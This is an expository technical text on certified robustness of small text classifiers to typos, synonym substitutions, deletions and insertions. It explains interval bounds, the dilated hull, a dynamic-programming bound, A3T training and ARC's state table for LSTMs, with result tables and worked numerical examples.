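Huang and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on SST and on AG News, a collection of news items sorted into four topics. The SST networks had one convolutional layer with 100 filters, each five symbols wide, followed by a ReLU, an average over the text and a final weighted sum. For AG News, they used filters ten characters wide and added two layers of 100 neurons. The character models learned their embeddings during training, while the word model used fixed GloVe vectors, a widely used set of pre-trained word embeddings. The results below date from 2019. Each cell lists ordinary, HotFlip and exhaustive accuracy, in that order.

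| Task | Ordinary training | Random edits added to the data | Adversarial training, with HotFlip | Training against the interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters, δ = 3 | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 |
| SST words, δ = 3 | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |
| AG News characters, δ = 2 | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

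On SST with character substitutions, adversarial training achieved slightly higher accuracy than interval training under the HotFlip attack, but far lower accuracy under enumeration of every permitted string. The interval-trained network classified 74.2% of the original test set correctly, and 73.1% of the test set stayed correct on every permitted string. Its accuracy on the original test set was 5.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

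Interval training helped much less at the word level on SST, where it beat adversarial training by 1.9 points in exhaustive accuracy but lost 3.3 points in ordinary accuracy. No sentence had more than 5,136 variants in this setting, so a user could have tried them all. At the character level, an input could have over 1.4 million variants on SST and up to 260,282 on AG News at δ = 2, and enumeration was infeasible for AG News at larger δ. HotFlip missed more errors on these larger spaces, and interval training had a bigger advantage.

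In these experiments, Huang and colleagues allow only one alternative for each character, rather than every neighbouring key. This matches their count for the "million times" sentence, which has 26 letters. One alternative per letter gives 26 strings with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, which add up to the 2,951 reported. If the alternative for an e is r, the certificate does not cover mistyping it as w. A rule that listed every adjacent key would have several times as many vertices, and the hull would be at least as large.

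Enumeration establishes how robust these networks are, but the method's practical value depends on how much of that robustness the bounds can prove. Huang and colleagues found that, for networks trained against the bound, the proven robustness was comparable to the robustness found by enumeration. For the other networks, the bounds were very loose. They suspected that large hulls were the cause, since the GloVe vectors of synonyms can lie far apart and the hull grows with the distance between them.

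To test this, they repeated the word experiments with counter-fitted embeddings. The number of sentences that the verifier could prove rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for the ordinarily trained network at δ = 1. HotFlip accuracy and exhaustive accuracy also improved, though ordinary accuracy fell slightly. This fits what Jia and colleagues saw in their learned layer. After training against the bound, the boxes were narrower than with the original GloVe vectors for 78.2% of the words that had neighbours, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training. In both cases, verification worked better when words that the rules allow to be swapped had similar embeddings.

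Huang and colleagues studied only convolutional and fully connected networks with few layers. They expected the bounds to loosen as depth increases, and they left recurrent networks and attention for later work.

### Counting the substitutions one by one

The hull is hard to transfer to other architectures because it needs a first layer that computes weighted sums and combines several positions. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that if a transformer's first layer processes each position separately, each neuron's bounds reflect only the substitutions at its own position, with their displacement overstated by a factor of δ. The intervals are then wider than if the verifier had ignored the budget and allowed every word to change.

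Their alternative postpones the counting until the end. Instead of two numbers, the verifier computes two linear functions of the input embeddings for the output, one that never exceeds the true value and one that never falls below it. For a string of words v₁, …, vₙ, the lower function has the form

b + W₁·e(v₁) + … + Wₙ·e(vₙ),

where e(v) is the embedding of word v, and the verifier has already computed the number b and the coefficients Wᵢ. It remains to find the smallest value of this expression when at most δ of the original words w₁, …, wₙ change. Each word contributes its own term, so one can work through the sentence from left to right. Let g(i, j) be the smallest value of b plus the first i terms when exactly j of the first i words have changed. Then g(i, 0) is the value with all the original words, and for larger j

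g(i, j) = min { g(i − 1, j) + Wᵢ·e(wᵢ), g(i − 1, j − 1) + min Wᵢ·e(w′) },

where the inner minimum runs over the permitted replacements w′ for word i. The first option keeps the word, and the second replaces it and uses up one unit of the budget. (When j = i, every word so far must have changed, so only the second option applies.) The lower bound on the output is the smallest of g(n, 0), …, g(n, δ). A method of this kind, which builds its answer from a table of smaller answers, is called a dynamic program.

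The upper bound uses maxima instead. In an example with δ = 2, the best replacements for three words would raise the output by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The table shows the largest possible increase after each word.

| Words processed | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | not possible |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The result is 0.5, from replacing the first and third words. The dilated hull would give 0.6 because it allows the first word to move twice as far, and the boxes would also give 0.6 because they allow all three words to be replaced. The dynamic program uses only real words and stays within the budget, so its answer is exact for the linear function. Any remaining looseness comes from the linear function. Computing that function requires intervals for the intermediate layers, which in the fastest version come from boxes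 that ignore δ.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on SST-2 with a one-layer transformer and a one-layer LSTM, truncating sentences to 32 words. Plain intervals certified 0.6% of the test set at every budget for an ordinarily trained transformer with 82.0% accuracy. Their tightest linear bounds with the dynamic program certified 65.0% at δ = 1, 51.2% at δ = 2 and 38.7% at δ = 6. The linear bounds certified nothing on an ordinarily trained LSTM.

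After certified training, the differences were much smaller. At δ = 6, the transformer reached a certified accuracy of 77.4% with linear bounds and 76.6% with plain intervals. The LSTM reached 76.6% and 76.2%, a gap well within the variation between training runs. The transformer's certified accuracy with linear bounds was 77.4% at every budget from one to six. Xu and colleagues finished training with plain intervals, which for these architectures meant training against changes to every word at once. A network that withstands such changes gains little from a limit on their number at test time. On short reviews with short synonym lists, counting substitutions carefully helped mainly with networks that had not been trained for certification.

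### Every symbol keeps its place

Work on word substitutions has continued, with some of it moving away from intervals. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) bounds how fast the output can change with each input coordinate and trains the network to keep these bounds small. The paper also objects that most certified defences assume knowledge of the attacker's synonym list, when attackers can choose their own words. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add bounds on the second derivatives. If Mⱼ bounds the first derivative for coordinate j, Tⱼₖ bounds the second derivative for coordinates j and k, and dⱼ is the change in coordinate j, the output can change by at most

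Σⱼ Mⱼ |dⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ |dⱼ| |dₖ|.

They call interval methods computationally demanding and conservative, and report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on the Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than with first derivatives alone. For context on the computational demands, Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in five seconds, and an epoch of training against the bound took two to four times as long as an ordinary one.

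The boxes, the dilated hull, the dynamic program and the bound in Bouri and colleagues all compare the two texts coordinate by coordinate, assuming that symbol i of the edited string stands where symbol i of the original stood. The boxes need this assumption to list the words allowed at position i, the hull needs it to subtract x from pₘ, and the dynamic program needs it to assign each change to one word. Swapping two neighbouring letters keeps the length and changes only two positions, so the hull can accommodate it.

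A deletion breaks the assumption. If a user deletes "to" from "to the movie", position 1 holds "the", position 2 holds "movie" and position 3 is empty. All three positions have changed, although the user made one edit. In a 30-word review, deleting the first word can change all 30 positions, so a substitution budget large enough to cover it would allow every word to change. Jia and colleagues listed handling insertions and deletions as future work.

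## A3T: bounding length-preserving rules and searching the rest

The dilated hull cannot cover deletions. An attack such as HotFlip can search for damaging deletions as well as substitutions, but it may miss the worst one. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues combined the hull and the attack in A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training), which computes bounds for rules that keep the length of the text and searches for damaging edits among those the remaining rules allow. A3T is only a training method, so it makes networks harder to fool but does not certify them.

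### From substitutions to swaps

Huang and colleagues built the dilated hull for rules that replace one symbol. The construction subtracts the original string's embeddings from the edited string's, position by position, so it works whenever the two strings have the same length, however many symbols the edit changes. A3T therefore uses it for every length-preserving rule. It lists the strings that a single use of the rule can make and moves each string's embedding δ times as far from the original's.

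For example, if the letters a, b, c and d have the one-number embeddings 1, 2, 3 and 4, the string "abcd" is the point (1, 2, 3, 4). A rule that swaps neighbouring letters can be applied in three places. With a budget of two, it produces three vertices besides the original point.

| After one swap | Embeddings | Vertex for δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| bacd | (2, 1, 3, 4) | (3, 0, 3, 4) |
| acbd | (1, 3, 2, 4) | (1, 4, 1, 4) |
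| abdc | (1, 2, 4, 3) | (1, 2, 5, 2) |

The only string that uses two swaps with no shared letter is "badc", or (2, 1, 4, 3), which lies halfway between the vertices for "bacd" and "abdc".

For swaps, the hull also preserves a relation that a box at every position loses. A swap changes two positions at once, and the changes can cancel. If a neuron gives neighbouring positions the weights w and w′, and letters with embeddings a and b stand there, swapping them changes the neuron's sum by

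(w − w′)(b − a).

When the weights are equal, swapping two letters doesn't change the sum, and the hull bounds it exactly because both letters have moved at every vertex. The boxes bound each position separately, as if the swap were two unrelated substitutions. For embeddings 2 and 5 and weights of 1, the sum is always 7, but the boxes allow any value in [2, 5] at each position, which gives a range of [4, 10] for the sum.

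### One factor for several rules

For a specification with several length-preserving rules, A3T lists every string that one use of any one rule can make. Call these strings x₁, …, xₘ, and let the same letters stand for their embeddings. The vertices are x itself and

vᵢ = x + (δ₁ + … + δₙ)(xᵢ − x), for i = 1, …, m.

As before, the list contains only single-edit strings, however large the budgets are.

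Zhang and colleagues illustrate the formula with the string "cc" and two rules, each with a budget of one. One rule replaces a letter with the one before it in the alphabet, and the other with the one after it. If we number the letters by their place in the alphabet, "cc" is the point (3, 3). The four single-edit strings are "bc", "cb", "dc" and "cd", and the common factor is 1 + 1 = 2. The vertices therefore lie at (1, 3), (3, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 5), and the hull is a diamond around (3, 3). It contains "bd" and "db", the two strings that use both rules.

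The diamond also contains "bb", which requires two applications of the predecessor rule, although that rule's budget is one. The common factor limits the total number of edits but allows them all to come from one rule. With a budget of two swaps and two substitutions, the factor is four, so the hull includes four swaps or four substitutions.

This costs precision. A neuron that adds the two coordinates gives 6 for "cc" and between 5 and 7 for the strings that the rules can make, but the hull gives [4, 8]. Handling the rules separately would avoid this loss. For any weighted sum, a sound upper bound is

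value at x + Σᵢ δᵢ · max(0, largest increase that one use of Tᵢ causes).

For "cc", the predecessor rule can only lower the sum and the successor rule can raise it by 1, so the bound is 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, which is exact. This calculation uses only the single-edit strings that A3T already lists.

### Why the hull contains every edited string

The appendix to the A3T paper proves in three steps that the hull is sound. Only the first two steps go beyond the argument for substitutions. E(y) denotes the embeddings of a string y, and δ is the sum of all the budgets.

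1. A single edit j moves the original by a displacement Δⱼ, the embeddings of the edited string minus E(x). The displacement is zero outside the substring that the edit replaces.
2. Let y be a string made by k edits. The edits do not overlap, so they change different positions and their displacements add: E(y) = E(x) + Δ₁ + … + Δₖ.
3. No rule exceeds its budget, so k is at most δ. As with substitutions, E(y) is then a weighted mean of vertices, E(y) = (1 − k/δ) E(x) + (1/δ)(v₁ + … + vₖ), and lies inside the hull.

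The last step uses the fact that a convex set contains every weighted mean of its points. Zhang and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of points. They set one point aside and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, so the mean of the remaining points is in the set by the induction hypothesis. The full mean lies on the line segment between this mean and the point set aside, so it is also in the set by convexity.

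The proof depends on the rule that edits may not overlap. Swapping the first two letters of "abc" and then the last two of the result gives "bca", which moves (1, 2, 3) to (2, 3, 1), a displacement of (1, 1, −2). The single swaps have displacements (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), so combining them into (1, 1, −2) requires the first once and the second twice. Those three uses exceed the budget of two, so "bca" lies outside the hull. The specification also excludes "bca", because the two swaps share a letter.

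The theorem's wording covers "every specification", but its proof embeds only strings of one fixed length, so the theorem applies to length-preserving rules, the case for which the paper defines the hull.

### How deletions escape the hull

To see what goes wrong with deletions, take (1, 2, 3, 4) again, allow any two symbols to be deleted, and fill the empty places at the end with 0. Deleting the first two symbols gives (3, 4, 0, 0).

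| Symbol deleted | Result | Third coordinate | Third coordinate after dilation by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (2, 3, 4, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| second | (1, 3, 4, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| third | (1, 2, 4, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| fourth | (1, 2, 3, 0) | 3 | 3 |

The third coordinate is 3 in the original string and 3 or 4 after any single deletion. In the dilated hull it ranges from 3 to 5, so the hull excludes a string that the rule allows, whose third coordinate is 0.

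A verifier that used this hull could issue false certificates. Let a classifier err whenever the third coordinate falls below 1, and let L be 1 minus that coordinate. The hull gives L an upper bound of 1 − 3 = −2, so the verifier reports a proof. But the real string (3, 4, 0, 0) has L = 1, so the classifier gets it wrong.

The proof fails at its second step, which assumes that displacements add. Deleting the first symbol has the displacement (1, 1, 1, −4), and deleting the second has (0, 1, 1, −4). Their sum is (1, 2, 2, −8), but deleting both symbols moves the string by (2, 2, −3, −4). Each deletion shifts every later symbol left, so its effect depends on the other deletions. Insertions cause the same problem by shifting later symbols right.

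Combining a single deletion with a substitution can also produce a string outside the hull. With a budget of one for each, deleting the first symbol and replacing the 4 with a 9 produces (2, 3, 9, 0). The substitution alone puts the 9 in the fourth place, and no single edit puts it in the third, so the hull's third coordinate still goes no higher than 5. A specification that allows only one edit in total avoids the problem, because the list of single-edit strings then contains every case.

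### A box for every slot

A crude repair restores soundness. For each slot, the verifier lists every symbol that the permitted edits could move there and draws a box around the symbols' embeddings. With up to two deletions, slot i can hold symbol i, i + 1 or i + 2 of the original, or padding near the end. The four slots in the example get the boxes [1, 3], [2, 4], [0, 4] and [0, 4], which together contain (3, 4, 0, 0). An insertion rule would add the symbols that it inserts and those that it can shift in from the left. A synonym rule would add each synonym to the list for every slot that the original word can reach.

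The boxes are valid but loose because they let each slot shift independently, whereas real deletions can only make the shift grow from left to right. For example, slot 1 can hold the third symbol while slot 2 holds the second, which reverses their order. Even before mixing coordinates, the four lists allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, but up to two deletions produce only 11 strings. For a neuron that adds all four numbers, the real strings give values from 3 to 10, while the boxes give [3, 15].

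The boxes also don't capture the user's limit on the number of edits. If any word can be deleted, every slot's list has at least two different entries even when only one deletion is allowed. A review of several hundred words then has several hundred boxes of nonzero width, and these widths add up in every weighted sum.

Training helps less here than it did with synonyms. Jia and colleagues' networks could learn more similar embeddings for the words on a synonym list because those words meant nearly the same thing. The words on a slot's list are related only by having appeared next to each other in a review. In a large collection of text, "not" appears next to "good", "bad" and thousands of other words. A network that gave all these neighbours similar embeddings would have little information left for classifying text.

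### Searching some rules and bounding the others

Zhang and colleagues instead handle length-changing rules by search. Given a specification S and a training example x with label y, A3T estimates the worst-case loss as follows.

1. Split S into S_aug, the rules to search, and S_abs, the rules to bound. Each rule keeps its budget.
2. Search the strings that S_aug allows and keep the k most damaging ones.
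3. Around each of these k strings, build the dilated hull for S_abs, propagate it through the network as intervals, and compute an upper bound on the loss.
4. Return the largest of the k bounds.

Training then minimizes a combination of this value and the ordinary loss, introducing the worst-case part gradually, as in other methods that train against a bound.

Zhang and colleagues test two search methods. A3T(HotFlip) uses HotFlip's gradient estimates and beam search. A3T(search) tries every string that S_aug allows to find the worst one, which is feasible because S_aug is much smaller than S. For up to two deletions among the first 30 characters, there are 1 + 30 + 435 = 466 strings to try. Other attacks could be used instead, such as MHA, which the paper mentions and which finds damaging word substitutions by random sampling guided by gradients.

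A3T builds the hull around a string the search has already edited, so the hull can include strings in which an edited character is edited again. For example, the search might turn "form" into "from", and a hull for neighbouring keys around "from" contains "feom", which the specification excludes. The extra strings make training somewhat harder than the specification requires, but they are often plausible typing errors.

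### Why the result is not a certificate

The number that A3T returns can be higher or lower than the true worst-case loss. The hull raises it by including impossible points, while the search lowers it by discarding strings that may have had a higher loss. The second effect can be larger than the first. For example, suppose the input is "to the movie" and the allowed edits are up to two stop-word deletions and one substitution of "film" or "movies" for "movie". The table gives invented values of L, where a negative number means a correct answer.

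| After the deletions | L without substitution | True maximum of L with substitution | Bound from the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the movie | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| the movie | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| to movie | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| movie | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With k = 2, the search keeps "to movie" and "the movie", which have the highest values before substitution. A3T then returns the larger of −0.1 and −0.2, which is negative, although the classifier errs on one of the strings that come from "movie". The search ranked all four strings correctly by their values before substitution, but it missed the error because a deletion that looked harmless became harmful when combined with a substitution.

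Bounding the hull around all four strings would give 0.3, a valid upper bound on L. The same procedure would be sound in general, because every string in S(x) comes from some string in S_aug(x) by edits that S_abs allows, but it would need one verifier run for every string in S_aug(x). A review with ten stop words and a budget of two deletions would take 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 runs, which is feasible, but allowing the two deletions anywhere in a 300-character text would take 45,151. The A3T paper doesn't attempt this, and Zhang lists no certified accuracy for A3T-trained networks, on the grounds that the method cannot certify them.

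### The nine test settings

The experiments, from 2020, use small convolutional networks. For SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, Zhang and colleagues trained the same character-level and word-level models as Huang and colleagues. For AG News, they used a smaller character-level model with the same number of layers. They chose by hand which rules to search and which to bound.

| Level | Rule | Treatment in A3T |
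|---|---|---|
| Characters | swap two neighbours | search |
| Characters | delete a character | search |
| Characters | insert a neighbouring key to the right of a character | search |
| Characters | substitute a neighbouring key | bound |
| Words | delete a stop word | search |
| Words | duplicate a word | search |
| Words | substitute a synonym | bound |

A3T searches over swaps, although the hull can bound them. The main results therefore test the hull only on substitutions, for which Huang and colleagues had already used it. Only a side experiment uses the new part of the theorem.

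Every specification combines a substitution rule with one or two of the searched rules. To measure exhaustive accuracy, Zhang and colleagues had to keep the perturbation spaces small enough to enumerate. On AG News, each rule has a budget of two, but edits are limited to the first 35 characters when substitutions are combined with swaps, and to the first 30 when they are combined with deletions or insertions. In the character-level SST2 specifications, edits can occur anywhere, but each rule has a budget of one. The word-level specifications have budgets of two and allow edits anywhere.

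Edits confined to the opening of a news item can change its label. An ordinarily trained network correctly classified an AG News item beginning "ky. company wins grant to study peptides" as science and technology. After two swaps of adjacent letters and two substitutions of neighbouring keys, the item began "yk. compnay wins granf to st8dy peptides", and the network classified it as world news.

The table lists exhaustive accuracy in per cent. Training on random edits adds one randomly edited string per example, and HotFlip training uses the attack on the whole specification without bounds.

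| Task | Rules | Ordinary | Random edits | HotFlip training | A3T(HotFlip) | A3T(search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News characters | swap, substitute | 60.1 | 68.2 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| AG News characters | delete, substitute | 62.5 | 69.4 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| AG News characters | insert, substitute | 59.0 | 69.7 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| SST2 words | delete stop word, synonym | 64.4 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
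| SST2 words | duplicate, synonym | 47.9 | 49.7 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 62.7 |
| SST2 words | delete stop word, duplicate, synonym | 42.4 | 46.2 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 59.8 |
| SST2 characters | swap, substitute | 23.0 | 28.2 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 38.7 (printed as 48.7) |
| SST2 characters | delete, substitute | 25.8 | 29.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 | 44.8 |
| SST2 characters | insert, substitute | 24.4 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 44.7 | 55.2 |

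For swaps with substitutions on SST2 characters, the published table lists an exhaustive accuracy of 48.7 for A3T(search) and a gain of 15.7 over ordinary training. Ordinary training reached 23.0, so a gain of 15.7 would make the accuracy 38.7. Zhang reprints both numbers unchanged. The correct accuracy is probably 38.7, because the paper's text reports average advantages for A3T(search) of 20.3 points over ordinary training, 14.6 over random edits and 6.7 over HotFlip training, and all three match 38.7 but not 48.7. This correction reduces the method's lead over HotFlip training in that setting from 13.9 points to 3.9.

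### How much the bounds contributed

A3T(search) has the highest exhaustive accuracy in all nine settings, with an average lead of 6.7 points over HotFlip training. This lead comes both from replacing part of the attack with bounds and from enumerating the rest instead of relying on HotFlip's estimates. A3T(HotFlip) makes only the first change, so it is the fairer test of the bounds. It leads HotFlip training by 2.4 points on average, and enumeration adds another 4.3.

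In eight of the nine settings, A3T(HotFlip) did at least slightly better than HotFlip training. The exception was deletion with substitution on SST2 characters, where it reached 32.9 against 38.0 for HotFlip training. A3T(search) reached 44.8 there with the same bounds for substitutions, which suggests that the problem was how A3T(HotFlip) chose its deletions. HotFlip treats a deletion as a long run of character flips, and its estimates may be poor for such large changes. In A3T, it also chooses the deletion without accounting for the substitution that follows. The tables give one figure per setting and no spread between training runs, so chance could explain part of this gap and most of the smallest ones.

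On AG News, the A3T networks became almost completely robust to the edits tested. For swaps with substitutions, A3T(search) classified 86.9% of items correctly when unedited and 86.8% correctly on every permitted variant. Ordinary training reached 87.5% on unedited items, but its accuracy fell by more than 27 points under the edits. A network that learns to cope with a damaged opening can still use the rest of the item, so these results are weak evidence of robustness to typing errors spread through the whole text.

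The character-level task on SST2 is much harder. One swap and one substitution reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 77.0% to 23.0%. A3T's best result on this task, 55.2% for insertions with substitutions, is 16 points below the same network's accuracy on unedited sentences. A3T also lowered accuracy on unedited SST2 sentences. For the specification with three word-level rules, it fell from 82.4% to 77.7% with A3T(search), compared with 81.2% after HotFlip training.

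On SST2 characters, choosing a training method by HotFlip accuracy would have meant picking the wrong one. HotFlip training has higher HotFlip accuracy than A3T(search) in every setting, but A3T(search) has higher exhaustive accuracy.

| Rules | HotFlip training: HotFlip accuracy | HotFlip training: exhaustive | A3T(search): HotFlip accuracy | A3T(search): exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| swap, substitute | 63.9 | 34.8 | 57.1 | 38.7 |
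| delete, substitute | 67.1 | 38.0 | 62.5 | 44.8 |
| insert, substitute | 70.4 | 33.4 | 65.0 | 55.2 |

Huang and colleagues had found a similar mismatch for substitutions in networks trained on HotFlip's own examples.

### Bounding the swaps as well

Swaps and substitutions preserve length, so A3T can bound a specification made up only of these rules without any search. Zhang and colleagues trained networks this way on two tasks. On AG News, exhaustive accuracy was 86.9%, practically the same as with either version of A3T.

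On SST2 characters, accuracy on unedited sentences fell to 58.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common labels. A3T(HotFlip) kept 73.6% and A3T(search) 70.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to over-approximation. The size of the dilation cannot explain why only SST2 was affected, because the dilation factor was larger on AG News (four) than on SST2 (two). The position of the edits probably matters more. On AG News, edits could affect only the convolution windows near the start, while on SST2 they could affect every window, and interval arithmetic after the first layer treats each window as if the whole edit budget applied to it.

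The exhaustive accuracy of this SST2 network is uncertain. The paper and Zhang both report 47.0% and describe it as higher than with ordinary training but much lower than with either version of A3T. That description only fits a value between 23.0% and 35.2%, so either the number or the description is wrong. The fall in ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on this figure and is enough to explain why one might search swaps even where a sound bound exists.

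### Larger budgets than in training

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the robustness extends beyond the budgets used in training. They took word-level networks trained for up to two stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions, then varied one budget at a time from one to four.

| Budget raised from 1 to 4 | Loss for A3T(HotFlip), points | Loss for A3T(search), points | Loss for the other training methods, points |
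|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-word deletions | 1.6 | 1.1 | at least 1.7 |
| Synonym substitutions | 2.1 | 1.4 | at least 4.2 |

For deletions, A3T(HotFlip) is barely better than the best of the other methods. Its advantage is clear for synonym substitutions, which A3T bounds during training. This fits the training method, since the hull covers every permitted substitution, while the network trains on only a few deletions found by search.

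The synonym rule does not always produce natural text. In one of the paper's examples, changing "a dream cast of solid female talent" to "a dreaming casting of solid female talent" changes an ordinarily trained network's prediction from positive to negative. The edited phrase still reads as praise, but few people would write it. Part of the measured gain on words is therefore robustness to awkward substitutions from a paraphrase database.

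### Where A3T stops

A3T's user must decide which rules to search and which to bound. Zhang and colleagues treat the split as a setting to tune and leave automatic splitting to later work. The user has no choice when every rule changes the length, as stop-word deletion and word duplication do. There is then nothing to bound, and they note that A3T becomes plain HotFlip training.

A3T(search) gave the best results but is harder to scale than A3T(HotFlip). For every training example, it goes through the strings in the searched part of the specification, and their number grows quickly with longer texts and larger budgets. Zhang and colleagues recommend A3T(HotFlip) for large spaces, although it did worse than A3T(search) in every setting they tested.

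The most restrictive requirement is that the network's first layer must compute weighted sums of the input, which the hull depends on. This rules out recurrent networks, which Zhang and colleagues concluded would need a new abstraction. They supplied one a year later in ARC, which can also certify the networks it trains.

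## ARC: tracking insertions, deletions and swaps through a recurrent network

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every position and carries forward only its state, so "movie" has the same effect on a given state whether it is the third word or, after a deletion, the second. Deleting an earlier word changes the state the network is in when it reaches "movie", but the network still receives the word's exact embedding. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used this property to build ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), which gives a sound bound for rules that change the length of the input.

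The later layers of the classifier depend only on the final state, so ARC needs to bound the set of final states that the network can reach:

F = { LSTM(z, h₀) : z in S(x) }.

Here LSTM(z, h) is the state after the network processes the string z starting from state h, and h₀ = 0. ARC computes a box that contains F, and ordinary interval arithmetic turns the box into bounds on the logits.

### Shared beginnings and joined states

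"To the movie" and "to the film" share the state after "to the", so a verifier can compute it once and store it. This doesn't save enough work, because an edit near the start of a string changes every later state, so the number of different states still grows about as fast as the number of strings.

ARC therefore also joins states that different strings produce. Suppose the rules allow one deletion, and the verifier has processed the first two words of "to the movie". Deleting "to" leaves "the", and deleting "the" leaves "to". These strings produce different states, but in both cases the deletion has been used and "movie" comes next, so the same continuations are possible. ARC puts both states into one interval and continues once from that interval.

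The verifier indexes a table by how much of the input it has processed and which edits it has used, because these are all it needs to determine which states it can join.

### The state table

Each entry in the state table has three indices: the number i of symbols written, the number j of input symbols consumed, and the edits spent, S′, which lists exactly how many times each rule has fired. The entry is the set

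H(i, j, S′) = { LSTM(z, h₀) : the edits S′ turn x₁…xⱼ into z, and z has length i }.

For "to the movie", H(2, 2, ∅) contains the state after "to the", and H(1, 2, {one deletion}) contains the states after "the" and after "to". The table starts from H(0, 0, ∅) = {h₀}.

Budgets are upper limits, whereas S′ counts exact uses. The set F is therefore the union of all the entries that have consumed the whole input:

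F = union of H(i, len(x), S′) over every length i and every S′ within the budgets.

With budgets δ₁ to δₙ, S′ can take (δ₁ + 1) × … × (δₙ + 1) values. This is the same decomposition as in the rule language.

The rule language cannot express "at most two edits of any kind" for a mixture of deletions, insertions and substitutions, and the workaround described earlier takes six verifier runs. Because the state table tracks exact counts of each edit, one run would be enough, though the paper does not use it this way. The verifier would compute only the entries whose counts add up to at most two, which are 10 of the 27 combinations that three budgets of two allow, and take the union of their final states.

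### Two cases for the last symbol

To compute an entry from earlier ones, consider how an edited string z ends. There are two possibilities.

1. No rule touched xⱼ. Then z ends in xⱼ, and the rest of z is a string of length i − 1 that the edits S′ make from the first j − 1 input symbols.
2. A rule Tₖ replaced the last sₖ input symbols with tₖ new ones. Then z ends in one of the replacements, and the rest of z has length i − tₖ and comes from the first j − sₖ input symbols, with one fewer use of Tₖ.

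Together they give the recurrence

H(i, j, S′) = { LSTM(xⱼ, h) : h in H(i − 1, j − 1, S′) }

∪ { LSTM(r, h) : r in fₖ(xₐ…xⱼ), h in H(i − tₖ, j − sₖ, S′ − Tₖ) }, for every rule Tₖ that applies.

Here a = j − sₖ + 1 is the position where the replaced substring starts, and S′ − Tₖ means S′ with one use of Tₖ removed. Rule Tₖ applies if S′ includes at least one use of it and φₖ(xₐ…xⱼ) = 1.

The recurrence enforces the conditions of the rule language without extra checks. In the second case it goes back by sₖ input symbols at once, so no two edits can change the same symbol. The match condition applies to the original string x, not a partly edited one, so all replacements happen in parallel. For the same reason, the recurrence would still work if φ also depended on the words around the substring. A rule could then delete "one of" before a superlative without having to match all four words.

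In this form the sets still contain one state for every string. ARC's interval form replaces each set with a box Ĥ. Write box(A) for the smallest box around the embeddings of the strings in A, ILSTM for an interval version of the LSTM, and ⊔ for the join. Then

Ĥ(i, j, S′) = ILSTM(box({xⱼ}), Ĥ(i − 1, j − 1, S′))

⊔ ILSTM(box(fₖ(xₐ…xⱼ)), Ĥ(i − tₖ, j − sₖ, S′ − Tₖ)), joined over every rule Tₖ that applies.

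The verifier leaves empty entries out of the joins. At the end, it joins all the boxes for the complete input into a single box F̂.

### "To the movie", entry by entry

A toy network whose state is a single number shows how the table fills up. It starts at 0 and updates its state by

new h = 0.5h + x,

where x is 0.2 for "to", 0.4 for "the", 1.0 for "movie", 1.2 for "film" and 0.9 for "movies". The specification allows one deletion of "to" or "the" and one substitution of "film" or "movies" for "movie". A dash marks an empty entry.

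| Input consumed | No edit | One deletion | One substitution | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | – | – | – |
| to | 0.2 | 0 | – | – |
| to the | 0.5 | [0.2, 0.4] | – | – |
| to the movie | 1.25 | [1.1, 1.2] | [1.15, 1.45] | [1.0, 1.4] |

The first column shows the network's ordinary run: 0.2, then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.5, then 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.25.

For the prefix "to", one deletion leaves the empty string, so the state is still 0. The entry for "to the" with one deletion uses both cases of the recurrence. If "the" is untouched, the deletion removed "to", and the network processes "the" from state 0, which gives 0.4. If the deletion removed "the", the state stays at 0.2, its value after "to". Joining the two states gives the interval [0.2, 0.4].

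In the last row, "movie" is not a stop word, so the deletion must have come earlier. Processing "movie" from [0.2, 0.4] gives

0.5 × [0.2, 0.4] + 1.0 = [1.1, 1.2].

A substitution instead puts "film" and "movies" into the box [0.9, 1.2]. From the unedited state 0.5, this gives 0.25 + [0.9, 1.2] = [1.15, 1.45]. From the state interval with one deletion, it gives [0.1, 0.2] + [0.9, 1.2] = [1.0, 1.4]. The join of the four final entries is

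1.25 ⊔ [1.1, 1.2] ⊔ [1.15, 1.45] ⊔ [1.0, 1.4] = [1.0, 1.45].

If "positive" is the correct label and the classifier outputs it whenever the final state exceeds 0.8, this interval proves that the classifier is robust on all nine strings. If the threshold were 1.05, the proof would fail, and the classifier would in fact not be robust, because "to movies" leads to the state 1.0.

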